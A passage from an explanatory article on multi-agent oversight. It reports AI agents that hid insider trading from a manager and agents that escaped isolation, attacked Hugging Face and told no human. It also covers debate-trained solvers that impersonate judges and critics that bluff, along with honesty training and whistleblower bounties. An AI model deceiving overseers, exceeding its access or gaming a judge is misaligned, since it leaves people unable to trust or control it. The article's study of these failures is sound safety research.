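Teams kept deceiving the manager in twice as many runs, but almost entirely because they traded on the tip about twice as often. If they had traded only as often as single agents, the figure in the last row would have been

$$0.354\times0.914\times0.998\approx32\%$$

instead of 62%. Working together made the models much readier to do something they would then hide. It barely changed how often they hid it, since single agents that traded already did so nine times out of ten.

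Onyame and colleagues kept the task the same and varied only whether and how agents interacted, so their experiment provides no evidence about team reward. Even the effect of interaction is hard to isolate, because the first team member's role included passing on private signals as well as public ones. That agent may treat a private tip as ordinary information, and the next agent may assume that somebody has approved using it.

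The gap in persistent deception between teams and single agents was widest, at 71 percentage points, when the firm's survival was at stake but the prompt stressed ethical conduct. Teams had the higher rate. When the prompt told agents to be ruthless, the gap was 19 points, largely because single agents also deceived the manager most of the time.

Honesty training roughly halved persistent deception, though it gave the agents no stake in what the manager knew. The researchers fine-tuned the models on general examples of disclosing harmful instructions and admitting earlier dishonesty, none of which involved trading. Persistent deception fell from 62% to 30% of team runs and from 31% to 16% of single-agent runs. A further step, called PACT, had each model write its own answers and trained it to choose words more like a small model that had already had the honesty training. This lowered the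 rates to 15% of team runs and 6% of single-agent runs.

Here, too, the models improved mostly by trading on the tip less often. After the first stage of honesty training, teams traded on it in 37% of runs and hid the reason from the manager in 32%. So about 86% of the teams that traded still hid the reason, compared with 91% before. That stage therefore did little to make reports from teams that had already broken the rules more reliable.

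### Agents that told only each other

The Avalon tests reconstructed situations from a real incident. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software weaknesses. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to exchange messages, gained access to the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a group that evaluates AI models, reports that about 1,200 agents were on the message board and about 700 joined the attack.

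These agents had no team reward. Each had its own task and expected to be scored on that task alone. Many still shared findings that were of no use to themselves, and some risked failing their own task to get information for the others. OpenAI believes that the unauthorised communication began as a generalisation from training in which agents could delegate work and talk to each other. If that is right, the agents extended a habit of cooperation to agents that were not their teammates, but not to the people running the test.

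METR used a language model to search about 1,300 transcripts for agents that tried to alert a human. It found between three and six that considered it and none that did. Some decided that reporting wasn't part of their task or saw no easy way to reach anyone, and some posted about the problem on the message board instead. An automatic search can miss cases, but METR also found that agents often recognised that the attack was out of bounds, so they had many chances to report it.

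A few agents refused to take part but didn't alert anyone. The Avalon agents had also refused without telling anyone, even though they had a named person or office to report to. The agents in the incident would have had to look for one. The incident is evidence that agents can keep things from people without sharing a reward, which makes it harder to blame team reward for the decline in Avalon's reports.

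### Opposite rewards

If agents with a common interest have no reason to expose each other, a designer can give them opposing interests. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a game in which two agents argue for different answers in front of a human judge, and each is rewarded only for winning. The proposal depends on the claim that it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, both agents do best by telling the truth as convincingly as they can.

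Each debater's reward gives a weight of −1 to the other's payoff. As with the Blue and Red teams, these rivals have no reason to inform one another, but they have a strong reason to inform a third party about each other. This is attractive because an opponent as capable as the agent that wrote an answer finds the flaw in it, and the judge only has to recognise the flaw once it is pointed out. Since the debaters are also the critics, criticism improves as the debaters become more capable.

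This works only if the judge can tell real flaws from made-up ones, as an example with hypothetical numbers shows. Suppose a judge alone accepts 80% of correct answers and 70% of wrong ones, so being right raises an agent's chance of acceptance by only 10 percentage points. Now add a critic. If pointing out real flaws cuts the acceptance of wrong answers to 30%, while made-up objections cut the acceptance of correct answers only to 75%, the advantage of being right grows to 45 points. But if made-up objections are as damaging as real ones, both rates fall by the same amount and the advantage stays at 10 points.

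For years the evidence on whether debate helps judges was mixed. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) describes earlier experiments in which people debated for one or two turns about texts the judge hadn't read. These debates didn't significantly improve the judge's accuracy. The paper also dropped a rule from the 2018 proposal that a judge automatically votes against any debater caught in a lie. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) asked whether debate gives a weak judge a better signal of which answers are correct. Without training, debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

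### Training a solver and a critic

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, report the best result for debate so far. At Google DeepMind, they trained a model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash family on hard mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. One copy wrote a solution and another wrote a critique of it. The judge then voted eight times on whether the solution was correct. The solver's reward was $r$, the share of votes in its favor, and the critic's was $1-r$. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

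Without a critic, the solver soon learned to fool the judge, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. By the time training was 30% complete, about 90% of its solutions contained text that impersonated the judge or another participant. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer and the solver remained accurate. Its best accuracy on new problems was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a model trained directly on the right answers.

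Slower learning may explain some of this stability, because the debate runs used a quarter of the usual learning rate and only half of each batch for solutions. It's less likely to explain the higher peak. In preliminary tests, critics that didn't learn alongside the solver gave no such benefit, which suggests that the critic has to improve as the solver does.

The solver and critic shared one set of weights but remained opponents, as the earlier derivation predicts for copies with individual rewards. Their two rewards always added up to 1, apart from small penalties for length and format, so training both copies on the sum as a shared reward would have taught them almost nothing. For the same reason, they had nothing to gain from colluding within a debate.

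However, the critic did not become honest. One prompt told it to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. By the end it rarely did, because conceding lowered its reward even when the solution was right. With the standard judge, it mostly pointed to skipped steps or quibbled about the wording of the problem. When the researchers gave it a weaker judge that could not reason before answering, it mainly bluffed, for example by inventing quotations from the solution. Letting the solver reply made the judge more reliable again, but the solver then also began using capital letters and accusations.

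Kenton and colleagues had to limit critiques to 150 words because without a limit the critic won almost every debate by writing at length. They expect debate training to produce agents that exploit the judge unless designers restrict them. They mention a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which solvers became more accurate while critics learned to win with spurious objections.

A dishonest critic may be acceptable to someone who wants only good solutions. Under the 2018 proposal, people can use the trained agent's answers without running the debate, so nobody needs to read the critiques. But someone who wants to hear about problems inside a team needs the critic's statements, and training made those less truthful.

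### Rhetoric in front of human judges

People can also be poor judges of a debate. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people each read a debate between two language models about who committed a crime in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical trick, such as needless jargon, extra length or a logical fallacy. The tricks moved verdicts towards the side that used them by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). That side sometimes accused the real culprit and sometimes an innocent suspect, so the shift was unrelated to who was guilty.

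The experiment probably overstates the problem, because Liu and colleagues rewrote one side's speeches to add a trick but left the other side's unchanged, so the opponent could not object to the trick or use it too. They also kept only debates in which the trick had swayed at least one of six language models, and all the debates came from four stories. But they wrote the tricks by recipe, whereas a debater trained on thousands of verdicts could learn what works on its particular judge, as the DeepMind critic did.

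Even a modest shift matters if only one side benefits from it. In the invented example above, a right answer earned the solver 0.45 more than a wrong one. Rhetoric that made the judge accept wrong answers 8.6 points more often, without affecting right ones, would lower this advantage to about 0.36, which still favours the truth. With the unaided judge, where the advantage was only 0.1, it would remove nearly all of the incentive to be right. Rhetoric is therefore most dangerous when the judge is already weak, which is the situation people proposed debate for.

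### Paying for reports

A designer can reward agents for reporting problems to an outsider instead of making them opponents. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) proposes whistleblower agents that earn a bounty when they flag suspicious behaviour and an overseer confirms it. Some whistleblowers would only monitor other agents and have no stake in what those agents are competing for.

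Separating the observer from the team matters a great deal under a team reward. Suppose a team gains 10 points from cheating and loses them if anyone reports it. A bounty has to exceed 10 points to make reporting worthwhile for a team member, but it only has to cover the effort of reporting for an observer with no stake in the team's score. A large bounty inside the team is also easy to abuse, because one member could break a rule so that another could report it, and the whole team would share the bounty.

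A bounty can also discourage false alarms, which the debate game does not. Let a confirmed report earn 3 points and a false one cost 1. An agent that thinks there is a problem with probability $p$ gains by reporting when

$$3p>1-p\quad\Rightarrow\quad p>\tfrac14$$

and it earns nothing for staying silent, so it has no reason to invent a problem when it sees none. The designer can raise the threshold by raising the penalty. A debate critic gains from any objection that the judge might believe, even if it is sure that the solution is correct.

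However, someone has to confirm the reports. In two experiments, Kenton and colleagues trained a critic on fixed solutions with known answers. The critic learned to judge solutions accurately when they rewarded it for giving the right verdict, but it learned only slowly when they rewarded it for getting the judge to reach the right verdict, perhaps because the judge was stubborn or inconsistent. So a model can learn to report accurately if the designer can check its reports, but persuading a weak overseer of the truth is harder. If the overseer confirms whatever sounds convincing, the bounty rewards persuasion, as debate does.

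OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the July test, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI is now expanding its use of automated graders that reward a model for identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. This should reduce the penalty for admitting failure to people outside the team, but an agent that reports a problem with its own task won't necessarily report its teammates.

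Zarov and colleagues plan to use Avalon's training method in later work to reward external reporting and whistleblowing. Designers could make reports checkable by planting faults in some teams' work and rewarding agents who report them. They would then have to test whether the agents also report faults that nobody planted, especially when doing so would lower their team's score.
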